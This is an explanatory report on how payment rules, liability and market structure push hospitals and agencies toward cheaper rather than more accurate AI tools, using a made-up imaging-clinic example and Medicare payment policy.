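# Designing incentives so that AI is adopted for better quality and not only for lower cost

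## Why adopters may choose cheaper AI over better AI

Organisations that provide services, from hospitals to banks to benefit offices, adopt artificial intelligence (AI) mainly to make those services cheaper to produce, usually by having it do work that staff did before, or to make them better. In this field, quality means what a service does for the people it serves, including its accuracy, its safety, how soon they get it and whether they can get it at all. Some systems improve both cost and quality. Often, though, an organisation must choose between a system that costs less and one that works better, and its choice depends largely on how it earns its money and who suffers when the system gets a case wrong.

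Economists, physicians and officials have proposed changing those conditions to make the better system worth buying. Most of the detailed proposals concern American health care, where fee schedules set prices for almost every service. Much of the rest concern government purchasing.

### Who decides, who pays and who bears the errors

In health care, different parties choose an AI system, pay for the care it is used in, and receive that care. The adopter, such as a hospital, clinic or physician practice, decides whether to use the system and buys it from the developer, the company that built it. The payer, an insurer or a government programme such as Medicare (the American federal insurance mainly for people 65 and over), pays the adopter for the service. The patient usually chooses neither the system nor the price, but is affected by the result. Public agencies have a similar division. An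 agency picks the software that assesses benefit claims, taxpayers fund it, and a claimant whom the software wrongly rejects goes without the money.

The gains from a good system are also spread among several parties. A hospital that buys software to catch heart failure early pays for the licence, retrains its staff and changes its routines. If the software works, some patients avoid a hospital stay, which benefits them and their insurer but loses the hospital income. The Peterson Health Technology Institute held a workshop on this problem with health-system, insurance and technology leaders. Its *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) lists among the main obstacles that returns are late, uncertain and go partly to organisations that bore none of the cost.

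A hospital that buys software to help it bill more completely also collects the extra money. Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024), in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, argue that the lack of suitable payment models has pushed tools with financial benefits ahead of tools with clinical ones. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, attributes hospitals' preference for administrative AI to its more reliable financial benefit.

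Errors by medical AI harm the patient first, and the law is unsettled on whether anyone else then has to pay. Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told an industry meeting that the health care provider is liable in most American states when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Anderson also described a "standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI laboratories over who is liable for systems that act on their own. The American Medical Association wants laws that shield physicians when an AI product injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Even a generous settlement cannot give a patient back the eight months in which a tumour went unnoticed.

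### Assistive and autonomous AI

How much an adopter can save depends on whether a person still has to look at each case. Assistive AI produces an output that a person reviews before anyone acts on it, while autonomous AI completes the task without a person reviewing each case. In PHTI's example of high blood pressure, an assistive system monitors a patient's readings between visits and drafts a change of dose, which a clinician approves or rejects. An autonomous system analyses the same readings and sends the new dose to the patient, with minimal involvement from a clinician.

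The AMA, which maintains the codes that American physicians bill with, classifies AI software a little differently. Its *CPT Appendix S* has three categories. Assistive software supplies data that a physician must interpret, augmentative software computes something new, such as a risk score, that feeds into the physician's decision, and autonomous software reaches an interpretation on its own. The autonomous category has three levels. At Level I, a physician still has to accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software alerts a physician and acts unless the physician stops it in time. At Level III, the software starts the treatment, and the physician reviews how it performs, typically over many interventions. In terms of the adopter's costs, Level I belongs with assistive AI, Level III is plainly autonomous, and Level II could belong with either, depending on whether anybody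 reads the alerts.

A single deployment can be both autonomous and assistive. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, suggested in March 2026 that AI could do the first reading of screening scans and radiologists could then double-check the abnormal ones, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace radiologists with AI*. The AI would work alone on every scan it called normal and assist radiologists with the rest.

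Assistive AI still requires paying a reviewer for every case. Autonomous AI removes that wage, so the marginal cost (the cost of serving one more case) falls towards the cost of computing. Autonomous systems therefore offer the largest savings, but they also expose patients to errors most directly, because no reviewer checks the output before it affects the patient.

### What each way of paying rewards

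American payers use three main payment methods. Fee-for-service pays for each visit, test or procedure, so it rewards volume. Capitation pays a fixed amount per person per period, whatever services that person uses, so it rewards savings. Under capitation, quality affects the provider's income only when poor care leads to expensive illness while the provider is still responsible for the patient. Pay-for-performance keeps the payment per service but adjusts it against targets. It rewards quality to the extent that the targets measure it, and some targets are purely financial. A typical hospital deals with several payers using different methods at once, which, according to PHTI, makes it impractical to redesign care only for patients whose insurers reward the change.

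Fee-for-service dominates, and it has a particular problem with AI. Payers set the fees largely by the time and skill that a service takes a human clinician. Amol Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, told Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-policy institute, that this basis no longer fits when one more use of an AI system costs close to nothing. If the work shrinks and the fee stays put, the difference goes to the adopter, who can also use the spare time to bill for more patients. (Whether and how fast payers should then cut the fee is a dispute about price-setting, and it matters a good deal to people who want savings to lead.)

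### An imaging clinic with two AI tools

In a made-up example of this conflict, an imaging clinic receives a $40 fee for each scan it reads. A wrong reading costs the patient $1,000 on average, counting late treatment, needless biopsies and all other consequences. The clinic can keep its human reader or buy one of two AI tools. Tool A is cheap but makes more mistakes than the human, while Tool B costs slightly more than the human and makes fewer.

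| | Cost per scan | Error rate | Clinic's margin | Harm to patients per scan | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | $30 | 2% | $10 | $20 | $50 |
| Tool A | $15 | 3% | $25 | $30 | $45 |
| Tool B | $32 | 1% | $8 | $10 | $42 |

The margin is the fee minus the cost of reading the scan. The harm is the error rate times $1,000, and the total cost to society is the cost of reading the scan plus the harm. The total excludes the fee, because the fee only moves money from the payer to the clinic.

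Suppose the clinic pays for none of the harm and its patients keep coming whichever tool it uses. It picks tool A, which earns it $25,000 over 1,000 scans, compared with $8,000 for tool B. Its patients suffer 30 errors instead of the 10 they would have had with tool B. The additional errors cost them $20,000, which is more than the extra $17,000 the clinic earns.

The table also shows that tool B earns the clinic $2 less per scan than the human reader, so the clinic would turn it down even if tool A did not exist. Tool A has a lower total cost than the human reader, $45 against $50 a scan, but the clinic gains $15 from the switch while patients lose $10. Anyone who objects to tool A must object either to that transfer or to the clinic's passing over an even better option.

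The ranking depends on what an error costs. Tool B costs $17 more per scan than tool A and avoids two errors in every hundred scans, so the two tie at $850 an error. Below that, tool A is the best choice for everyone together. Above $1,500 an error, tool A is worse than the human reader. The clinic can make its own decision without knowing what an error costs.

*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) has the same structure in algebra. In its model, T is the payment for the other services in a case and K is what those services cost the provider, both measured against existing care. Each human review pays the provider p and costs it w, with p larger than w. Going from existing care to care with AI changes the number of reviews per case from h₀ to h. H is the money value of the change in patients' outcomes and access, after any costs that fall outside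 the provider. Then:

Provider's gain per case = T − K + (p − w)(h − h₀)

Patients' value per case = H − T − p(h − h₀)

H, the term for how patients fare, appears only in the second line. Adding the two lines cancels T and p and leaves H − K − w(h − h₀), so payments affect how the gain is divided but not its size. The provider can also lose money from better AI through the last term of its line. If the AI is good enough that patients need fewer human reviews, h falls below h₀, and the provider loses the margin p − w on each review that is no longer needed. The clinic in the example avoids this loss because it receives $40 whether a human or the AI reads the scan, but a practice whose payer rewards only human readings would not avoid it.

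### Why patients do not correct the choice

In many markets, customers leave a seller who cuts quality. The imaging clinic's patients might do the same, but two things make this harder.

One reason is that patients cannot easily tell how good a tool is. If tool A misreads three scans out of 100 and tool B misreads one, at least 96 of the 100 patients would get a correct reading from either. Patients whose scans are misread may not find out for months, and even then they cannot tell whether the tool was bad or they were unlucky. Someone who has one scan a year could go to the same clinic for life without learning which tool it uses. AI may make this harder, since it can act, as Navathe put it to Penn LDI, "sometimes out of the patient's view". Adopters cannot judge quality especially well either. Jain and colleagues point out that regulatory clearance addresses whether a tool works, not whether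 it gives patients better care for the money. A clinic that wanted the better tool might therefore struggle to identify it.

The other obstacle would remain even if every patient knew the error rates. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence analyzed a monopolist who sets both price and quality. A seller who charges everyone the same price can raise it without losing anybody only by as much as the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, the one closest to leaving. The improvement's value to society, however, depends on what it is worth to the average customer. Spence attributed this market failure to prices, which do not reflect how much the customers who would have stayed anyway value quality.

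Suppose a phone company has 100 customers, earns $30 on each, and could staff its helpline properly for $3 a customer. Ninety of them would pay $5 more for a better helpline. The other ten are already on the verge of leaving and would pay only $1 more. The better helpline is worth $460 to the customers and costs $300. But if the company provides it and adds $1 to the bill, its profit falls from $3,000 to $2,800, and if it adds $5, it loses the ten and makes $2,880. So the company keeps the bad helpline. If the customers about to leave had been the ones who cared most about quality, the company might have spent too much on the helpline instead. Spence's argument therefore gives no general reason to expect low quality, because the result depends on which customers are about to leave.

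The payer has fixed the imaging clinic's price, so better readings can raise its revenue only by attracting or keeping patients. The clinic's margin per patient is $25 with tool A and $8 with tool B, so it would prefer tool B only if that tool brought in more than three times as many patients. A benefits office has even less financial reason to choose the better tool, because its claimants cannot go elsewhere.

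Spence also saw that a regulator therefore has to find out how much quality is worth on average across all customers, which no market price shows. Anyone who wants to reward the clinic for choosing tool B needs that number, or something close to it. In the example, it is given as $1,000 per error.

### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for technology that replaces workers and achieves little else. In Robohub's *study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives the examples of self-checkout machines and airlines' automated phone menus. He says they are "not really doing a fantastic job" but cut the firm's costs a little. Workers lose the tasks, and productivity rises too little for the firm to hire people for other work.

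A firm will automate a task whenever the machine is even slightly cheaper, so its decision doesn't guarantee a worthwhile gain. With self-checkout, for example, the shop's payroll shrinks partly because customers now do the scanning, so the payroll savings overstate the gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo are mainly concerned with jobs and productivity, but the same arithmetic applies to quality. If the clinic used a tool with the same 3% error rate as tool A but a higher running cost of $20 a scan, the total cost to society would be $50 a scan, the same as with the human reader. If the tool cost $29 a scan to run, the total would be $59. The clinic would still buy it to save a dollar a scan, but its patients would be $10 a scan worse off.

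### Five levers, and the case against pulling them

Proposals for closing the gap would change different parts of this set-up. Payers could adopt payment neutrality, paying the same amount for a service whether a person or an AI system performs it, so that adopters don't lose their fee by using AI. They could also use outcome-based payment, which depends on a measured result for the person served. Governments and other large buyers could score competing systems on quality, though some aspects of quality are non-contractible, meaning that nobody can specify or verify them well enough to write them into a contract. Courts and legislatures could assign liability for errors, so that the clinic or the developer bears part of the $1,000. Regulators could set standards for results or impose a review requirement, under which a person must check some or all of an AI system's decisions.

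Other people think that savings should come first and that these measures risk delaying cheap systems that already do some good. According to Radiology Business, Katz made a similar argument for AI first readings, saying they would bring "major savings" for hospitals and allow more women to get breast cancer screening. The imaging clinic example lends this view some support. One human reading costs as much as two by tool A, and for a patient who would otherwise get no scan, the alternative to a 3% error rate is no reading at all.

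## The case for letting savings lead

Much of what hospitals, schools and courts sell is people's time, which gets more expensive even when the work stays the same. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen noticed this in the 1960s while studying the performing arts. *Global health 2050* retells their example of a string quartet, which earned far more in 1965 than in 1865 for playing the same piece for the same length of time. Factory wages had risen because each worker produced more, and employers of musicians had to raise pay too or lose them. Economists now call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

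Health care seems to suffer badly from the Baumol effect. American medical prices have risen 35 percentage points more than consumer prices since 2000, and Reason's *AI Might Help Doctors Be More Efficient and Lower Medical Costs* (2025) follows the economists Alex Tabarrok and Eric Helland in blaming the Baumol effect rather than administrative bloat. In *Baumol's cost disease in acute versus long-term care*, Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2025) studied 23 OECD countries from 1971 to 2019. When wages outran productivity by an extra percentage point across the economy, health spending grew about 0.7 points faster. The pattern was weaker for acute care than for long-term care, but it held for both, although sceptics had expected high-tech hospital medicine to escape it. The study claims only a correlation, not that the wage gap caused the extra spending.

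AI that can do the work on its own would interrupt this process. For this reason, Paragon Health Institute's *Lowering Health Care Costs Through AI*, from a think tank that favours market reforms, sees the most promise in autonomous AI. A clinic needs roughly twice the staff to see twice as many patients, while software needs only a little more computing. AEI's *AI’s Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025) cites an estimate that existing AI could cut American health costs by up to $360 billion a year without harming quality. These are potential savings, and AEI doubts that providers who earn more by doing more will pursue them.

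### People who get no scan at all

The table for the imaging clinic covered only patients who already get a scan. Suppose 2,000 people nearby need one and the payer has $40,000 to spend. At $40 a scan, half go without. Suppose also that one in ten of those who go without has a condition a scan would have caught, and that missing it costs the same $1,000 as a wrong reading. Going without then costs an average of $100 per person. Tool A costs $15 to run, so the payer could cut its fee to $20 and cover all 2,000 people.

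| | Fee | People scanned | Harm from wrong readings | Harm from going without | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reader | $40 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Tool A | $20 | 2,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Tool B | $40 | 1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |

Tool A makes three times as many errors as the human reader but halves the total harm. Even if the clinic ran tool B at cost, for $32, the budget would cover only 1,250 people and the harm would be $87,500. Tool A results in less harm than tool B at $40 whenever the average harm from going without a scan is more than $50 per person.

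All of this depends on the budget. With another $40,000, the payer could give everyone tool B and avoid 40 errors, and society would gain a net $6,000, the same $3 a scan as before. People who want savings to lead reply that payers seldom find the extra $40,000.

Something close to this has happened with eye tests. Diabetes can damage the retina without symptoms, so guidelines recommend a yearly test, which many patients skip. From 2020, Johns Hopkins Medicine gave some of its primary care clinics an autonomous AI that examines photographs of the retina on the spot. The system caught 87.2% of cases in its main trial, while a skipped test catches none. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of patients tested rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at clinics that got the AI and stayed at about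 40% elsewhere. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the improvement was 7.6 points larger at the AI clinics. Testing there rose by 12.2 points among Black patients and by 13.7 points among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

Those clinics were not assigned at random, and the researchers counted tests rather than measuring whether patients kept their sight. A randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, makes the finding more believable. More young people in the AI group completed the exam, and more of those with disease went on to see an eye specialist, even though the comparison group got extra teaching about why the exam matters.

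The weak point in this argument is follow-up. In Rwanda, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, 51.5% of referred patients attended follow-up when AI gave them the result immediately, against 39.6% when they waited for a human grader. Immediate results helped, but about half of the patients who got them still did not attend. If half of the newly scanned patients in the imaging example never reached treatment, tool A's total harm would rise to $110,000, the same as tool B's.

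Cheap tools also don't reach poor places on their own. *AI Adoption in US Cancer Centers* reports that hospitals in wealthier, urban areas are much more likely to adopt AI. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that under-resourced clinics lag in adopting the same eye test that Johns Hopkins used. AI's accuracy may not carry over fully either. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that AI's advantage over clinicians disappears for disadvantaged groups. It still does not do significantly worse than clinicians for these groups, so it remains worthwhile for patients who have no clinician.

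Some people already use AI because they can't afford or get to a doctor. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, found that 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. In a West Health survey of recent users, 14% said one reason was that they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% said they couldn't get to a provider. But 14% said that what the AI told them had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made, and for them the fair comparison is between AI and a doctor.

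### How small a loss is small enough

Health economists call a treatment "decrementally cost-effective" if it is slightly worse than the alternative but saves enough money to justify the loss. Replacing the human reader with Tool A may qualify. In *Decrementally cost-effective health technologies in non-inferiority studies*, Darlington, Scarica and colleagues (2022) found 107 published examples. They express many of the losses in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Patients on one three-drug treatment for rheumatoid arthritis lost 0.016 QALYs over 48 weeks, about six days of full health, and the treatment saved about €14,000 per patient. Another option saved only €151 for every QALY lost, too little to justify the loss.

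Such trades improve health overall only if somebody spends the savings on other patients. Even then, economists disagree about how to weigh the loss. Darlington and colleagues note that society may want about twice as much money for giving up a QALY as it would pay to gain one. Under that weighting, tool A fails as a replacement for the human reader, because the clinic saves $15 a scan but the $10 loss to patients counts as $20. *Caveat emptor NICE*, named for the body that advises England's health service on what to fund, rejects this weighting. It holds that a service with limited resources must use the same threshold for health gains and losses, because refusing a saving denies some other patient a benefit.

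That reasoning is sound if the other patient exists and gets the money. For people who had no scan before, there is little to dispute, since each gains $70 on average from tool A.

Paragon Health Institute would be stricter with tool A than these economists. It wants regulators to stop requiring a clinician's help only if the AI is at least as accurate as the average clinician, adds no health risk, and gives results that patients can understand and act on by themselves. Tool A errs on 3% of scans and the human on 2%, so a regulator following Paragon could still require a clinician, and paying one would eliminate the savings.

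### A fee that starts high and falls

In the example, new patients benefit from the saving only because the payer cut the fee to $20. Amol Navathe and Sita Kottilil give a reason for such a cut in *Health Affairs* (January 2026), where they argue that fees based on clinicians' time overpay when the marginal cost of AI is close to zero.

Navathe told Penn LDI that prescription drugs are a useful comparison for pricing AI. An additional pill costs little to make, and manufacturers set prices to recover research costs and charge as much as buyers will pay. Makers of therapy apps already price their products in a similar way, by perceived value, although another user costs them almost nothing. Navathe thinks the comparison is limited because AI keeps changing, so a fixed price soon stops matching its value to health. He therefore wants regulators to require evidence of a meaningful clinical benefit.

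The "close to zero" figure is the cost of one more case and excludes what the adopter has already paid. PHTI's *Will Health Technology Meet the Affordability Moment?* (2026) describes a meeting where participants spoke of company-wide AI contracts costing eight figures a year and of engineers each using six figures' worth of computing. If a tool costs a hospital $300,000 a year for the licence, integration and monitoring, plus $1 a scan, the average cost is $31 a scan at 10,000 scans a year and $4 at 100,000. A $4 fee at the start would stop hospitals from buying the tool, but keeping the fee at $31 would end up paying them almost eight times what each scan costs.

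PHTI proposes a fee that moves between those two. Rates would start high enough to reward early adopters, and regular reviews would then adjust them as use grows, marginal costs fall and evidence accumulates. PHTI calls the aim "deflationary" payment, meaning that the total cost of caring for a given group of people should fall over the years, with results at least as good. Its executive director, Caroline Pearson, put it more bluntly: "technology doesn't need a living wage" (Shryock, 2026, *Why fee-for-service could push AI's health care costs up, not down*). She wants the money freed for other care and has no objection to doctors using AI to see more patients, but she objects to AI that raises the revenue from each visit without getting care to more patients or improving anyone's results.

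Medicare already has a falling rate of sorts. The American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025) describes a 2.5% cut to the work component of nearly all services that doctors don't bill by time. Officials will recalculate the cut every three years, and it applies whether or not a practice uses AI. Even if Medicare took 2.5% off the whole $40 fee each time, the fee would take about 80 years to fall to $20.

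### Who keeps the money

As long as the fee stays at $40, the clinic keeps all of tool A's savings and no more people get scans. Paragon Health Institute concedes that this is generally true of American medicine, because insurers fix rates in advance and no practice lobbies to be paid less when its costs fall. Insured patients rarely see the full price, so they don't shop around either.

So far the evidence supports the objectors. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) reported in April that physicians who adopted AI scribes, which write up visits, each billed for an extra $3,044 of work a year. Suhas Gondi, a physician and consultant, told Axios that without a competitive market such efficiencies "just lead to more profit." In June, Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) reported that the accounting firm PwC expected employers' medical costs to rise 9% the next year, with AI-assisted billing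 among the largest causes. The bank UBS expected insurers to compete away their own savings over time, but thought that large hospital groups might keep their advantage for years.

The billing evidence is about AI that raises revenue, though, and is less informative about AI that replaces expensive work at a lower fee. AEI would have employers and the government reward patients for choosing cheaper providers, so that a hospital that cuts its costs gains patients instead of losing income. PHTI describes one purchaser that was paying $1,300 for a colonoscopy at one site and $12,000 at another. The purchaser used its own records to negotiate a contract that limits each price increase to 5% a year. Paragon hopes for new competitors, because American states license doctors but not medical devices, so an AI service could sell nationwide and undercut a dominant local hospital. PHTI expects Medicare's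 ACCESS model, which pays for results, to attract highly automated newcomers because its rates are low.

This kind of competition protects what buyers can see. Patients notice the price and the wait, but they can't see the error rate, and most employers don't know whether the providers they pay for deliver good care. Clinics that compete for these customers on price will choose tool A, and they would also choose a tool with a 5% error rate if it cost $10.

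### When a falling fee shuts out the better tool

If the fee doesn't depend on quality, the imaging clinic earns $17 more per scan with tool A than with tool B. Cutting the fee doesn't change that gap, so it can't make the clinic choose tool B, but it can make tool B unaffordable. The clinic breaks even on tool B at a fee of $32 and loses money below that. Below $30, it loses money on the human reader too. A clinic that cared enough about its patients to give up $17 a scan could use tool B at a fee of $40, but at $20 it would lose money on every scan.

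A fee tied to the cheapest tool does damage when the payer cuts it faster than the better tool's costs fall. If wider use brought tool B's running cost down to $18, a $20 fee would exclude nobody. Developers can also anticipate the cuts and may never build tool B. Participants in PHTI's workshop expected a similar reaction from providers, who might avoid AI, use it only for patients on whom it is profitable, or move to services with higher margins.

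A payer could base the fee on the cheapest option that meets a minimum accuracy. If the limit were a 2% error rate, tool A would not qualify and the fee could not go below $30, so at least 667 of the 2,000 people would again go without. Paying $20 for tool A and more than $32 for tool B would keep both tools in use, but the payer would need to know how many errors each clinic makes.

### Evidence that would settle it

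Some trials have found AI to be both cheaper and more accurate than the people it replaces, and in those cases there is little to argue about. For tools like tool A, if savings deserve to lead, more people should be served after a payer cuts the fee. Most of the added patients should be people who had no care before, and their health should improve, not just the number of tests they get. The case is weaker if margins grow while prices stay the same, if the new users are mainly people who stopped seeing a doctor, or if the more accurate tools leave the market. Billing records can answer most of the questions about prices and the number of people served within a few years. Measuring error rates among people who used to get no scan will take longer, because someone has to find out later which of them were ill.

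## Paying the same fee whoever or whatever does the work

When software takes over a task that people have always done, payers have to decide how much to pay for it. One option is payment neutrality, which keeps the fee the same whether a person or software does the work. The imaging clinic's flat $40 fee is an example.

Many real fees are not neutral. A fee based on a clinician's minutes shrinks when AI saves time, and a fee that requires a clinician's work is not paid for an autonomous system. Payers can also depart from neutrality on purpose. An add-on payment gives the provider extra money for using a particular technology. A separate fee for AI can be lower than the fee for a person, on the grounds that software costs less to run. A cost-plus fee covers whatever the provider spent and adds a margin. *Valuing diagnostic AI* proposes a graded fee, modelled on Germany's medical fee schedules,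 in which a billing code records the shares of a diagnosis done by the AI and the physician, and the payment depends on those shares.

Some people support paying the same fee whether a person or AI does the work so that doctors don't lose money by using AI, while others support it so that payers don't spend more because of AI.

### Paying for the care and not for the tool

Sharif Vakili, a physician at Stanford, and his colleagues belong to the first camp. They published their proposal, "Don't pay for the tool, pay for the care", in *NEJM Catalyst* in March 2026. *Fee-for-service payment approach creates obstacles to AI adoption by physicians* (2026), from HFMA, an association of health-care finance managers, describes the problem behind the proposal. Clinical AI normally reaches patients as a medical device. The developer gets a billing code, an insurer agrees to cover the device, and a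 physician prescribes it. The insurer then pays for software that does work the physician used to do. Vakili told HFMA that prescribing such a device "takes away your easy visits" and that the doctor gets no share of the payment.

Doctors who use AI during their own visits can lose money as well. Suppose a doctor sees 14 patients in a seven-hour day and earns $120 for each half-hour visit, or $1,680 in total. If AI cuts the visit to 15 minutes and she bills by time, each visit brings in $60. She then earns $840 if no more patients come, or the same $1,680 as before if she fills the day with 28, and in both cases she has to pay for the AI.

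Vakili and colleagues propose that payers reimburse the physician for completed care, at a rate based on the care's complexity rather than the time it took. The AI would have to work through a validated workflow, and the physician would remain responsible for the patient. The physician would pay for the software licence out of the fee. Because digital workflows leave a record, payers could check that the care took place, and they could later tie payment to patients' results.

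Under this rule the doctor in the example keeps her $120 a visit, so she can earn $1,680 in half a day, or $3,360 in a full day with 28 patients. The payer's bill for a day of her time has doubled. The extra spending is probably useful if the additional 14 patients had been waiting months for an appointment, but probably not if they are healthy people whom the practice called in to fill the gaps. Vakili and colleagues accept that, without guardrails, extra capacity from AI can inflate use and cost.

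Katie Gilfillan, who directs HFMA's work on value-based care, prefers this proposal to Medicare's ACCESS model. She fears that ACCESS will move chronic care from patients' own doctors to technology companies, whereas a doctor who can bill for AI-supported care has a direct reason to adopt AI. But that doctor also chooses and pays for the software, and so has the same financial reason as the imaging clinic to buy the cheaper of two validated systems, even if it is less accurate.

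### Four fee rules at the imaging clinic

The table gives the clinic's margin per scan under four rules. The human reader costs $30 a scan, tool A $15 and tool B $32.

| Fee rule | Human reader | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat $40, whoever or whatever reads | $10 | $25 | $8 |
| Cost plus $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $40, plus $5 for using any AI | $10 | $30 | $13 |
| $40 for a human, $25 for AI | $10 | $10 | –$7 |

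If the payer covers the clinic's cost plus $10, the payer keeps all the savings. It pays $25 when tool A reads a scan and $40 when a human does. The clinic earns $10 either way, so it has no financial reason to do the work of installing new software. A clinic that cares about accuracy could choose tool B without losing income, but it would also earn $10 using a tool that costs $60.

Medicare pays for many outpatient drugs in a similar way, at their average sales price plus 6%. *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI* (Abramoff, Dai and Zou, 2024) considers the same arrangement for AI and warns that it could encourage overuse. A percentage markup also rewards clinics for choosing more expensive options. If the clinic received its cost plus 25%, it would earn $7.50 with the human reader, $3.75 with tool A and $8 with tool B. It would pick tool B only because that tool costs the most. With a tool that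 cost $50 and misread 4% of scans, the clinic would earn $12.50, more than with any of the other three.

Cost-plus payment also requires the payer to know the cost. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) explains why even hospitals often don't know it. Some pay for each use, some subscribe, and some run the models on their own machines. Vendors define the units they bill by, such as tokens (small chunks of text or data), and the same task can use more tokens in one language than in another. Staff time spent engineering, checking and supervising the system is even harder to assign to a single scan.

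The $5 add-on makes tool B more profitable than the human reader, at $13 a scan against $10. If tool B were the only AI on the market, the add-on would get the clinic to buy it. With both tools on sale, the clinic buys tool A, as it would have without the add-on, so the payer spends another $5,000 per 1,000 scans without changing the clinic's choice. Some or all of that money may go to the developer. At a flat $40, the clinic will pay up to $30 a scan for a tool before its human reader becomes more profitable. With the add-on it will pay up to $35, so a developer with no close competitor can raise its price by $5.

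A separate AI fee of $25 cuts the payer's bill but makes AI hard to sell, because the clinic earns no more from tool A than from the human reader and loses $7 a scan on tool B. Raising the fee to $42 would let the clinic earn the same $10 from tool B as from the human reader, but it would then earn $27 from tool A.

The add-on and the separate AI fee do not change tool A's $17 lead over tool B, because the clinic is paid the same for either tool. A graded fee like the one in *Valuing diagnostic AI* would not change it either, because both tools do the whole reading and would get the same code. A neutral fee therefore encourages the clinic to adopt AI that costs less than its staff, but does not by itself favour the better tool. The clinic would choose tool B under a flat fee only if tool B's cost fell below $15.

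To change the clinic's choice at today's costs, the payer has to pay it over $17 more for a scan with tool B than for one with tool A. That is reasonable, since tool B causes patients $20 less harm per scan. But the payer would have to reward accuracy, not the use of AI, so it would need to know the error rates.

### Bundling, reference prices and regular repricing

In 2024, the health economists Anna Zink, Michael Chernew and Hannah Neprash proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that Medicare combine several of these rules. Radiology Business' *How will Medicare pay for imaging AI?* reported that American regulators had by then approved nearly 900 AI products and that Medicare had set payments for about 10. Zink and colleagues expected developers to charge "what the market will bear" and pointed out that a generous separate payment encourages them to charge more.

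They would start by bundling the AI with the service it depends on. For software that analyses a heart scan, Medicare would pay one fee for the scan and the analysis together. AI that makes a service much cheaper would then spread without any extra payment. For the imaging clinic, this is the same as the flat $40 fee. It works for tool A, as Zink and colleagues predict, but leaves tool B unused.

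Where Medicare does set a separate fee, they would have it use reference pricing, which bases the fee on the price of comparable services, with or without AI, and not on the developer's asking price. They would have Medicare consider an add-on if the AI improves quality. They would also have it revise its fees regularly, including those for clinicians' work that AI has changed, because high initial payments, set when a developer has few competitors, could become entrenched, according to Harvard Medical School's *Transforming Healthcare with AI*.

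Of these measures, only the quality add-on treats tool A and tool B differently, and it has to be large. With an extra $5 for only tool B, the clinic would still earn less with tool B ($13) than with tool A ($25).

Medicare already makes add-on payments for new technology in hospitals, and it is tying them more closely to quality. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports in *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, approved an add-on of up to $137.53 a case in fiscal 2027 for software that flags urgent findings on body scans. CMS has also closed an alternative route to these payments, so every applicant from fiscal 2028 must show that its technology offers a substantial clinical improvement. Tool A, which is less accurate than the human reader, would presumably fail that test.

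Showing an improvement once, in an application, is easier than delivering it in every hospital. To qualify for the add-on, a technology must also bring substantial additional costs, and Navathe told Penn LDI that this may encourage developers to set high prices. The add-ons are temporary, he noted, and Medicare does not weigh the clinical improvement against the cost when it grants them.

### How Medicare pays for AI

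Medicare's longest experience with paying for autonomous AI comes from the diabetic eye exam that Johns Hopkins used. In August 2020 CMS announced that it intended to cover the first billing code written for AI, 92229, for exams in which software reads the photograph of the retina without a doctor. Medicare normally builds a fee from the clinician's work, the practice's expenses and malpractice insurance. This exam involved no clinician's work, and the formula for expenses had been designed for staff, equipment and supplies.

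CMS first let the regional contractors that process its claims set the price. For 2022 it set a national rate based on the value of modifying a contact lens, a service it thought used similar resources. The rate therefore reflects neither the price of the software nor the amount of sight it saves. The code isn't tied to a particular product, so a clinic collects the same fee whether it buys the cheapest authorised system or the most accurate one.

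The fee seems to have encouraged adoption. Abramoff and colleagues point to private insurance claims, in which use of the exam rose sharply as soon as Medicare's national payment began. They add that private insurers often follow Medicare's lead. (Abramoff is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, which sells one of these systems.) Many clinics don't bill for the exam, because it helps them earn quality bonuses that can be worth more than the fee.

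CMS justified the 2026 fee schedule, which introduced the 2.5% cut to the work component, by saying that certain procedures had long been overvalued and time-intensive care undervalued. Open Minds' *Final Medicare Physician Fee Schedule For 2026 Includes Policies To Address Undervaluation* quotes the statement. CMS estimated that all the 2026 changes together would lower radiology's payments by 2%, according to the radiology digest *2026 MPFS FR Detailed Summary Final*.

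An autonomous exam has no work component to cut, so the adjustment largely misses the services whose costs could fall fastest.

In July 2026 CMS went further, proposing a category called "Software as a Medical Service" for hospital outpatient care in 2027. According to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), the category would cover 36 services, 21 of which would move to payment groups for new technology at close to their 2026 rates. CMS conceded that Medicare's payment systems mainly price material resources, whereas the value of this software lies in its algorithms. It described 2027 as a transitional year while it worked out a better method.

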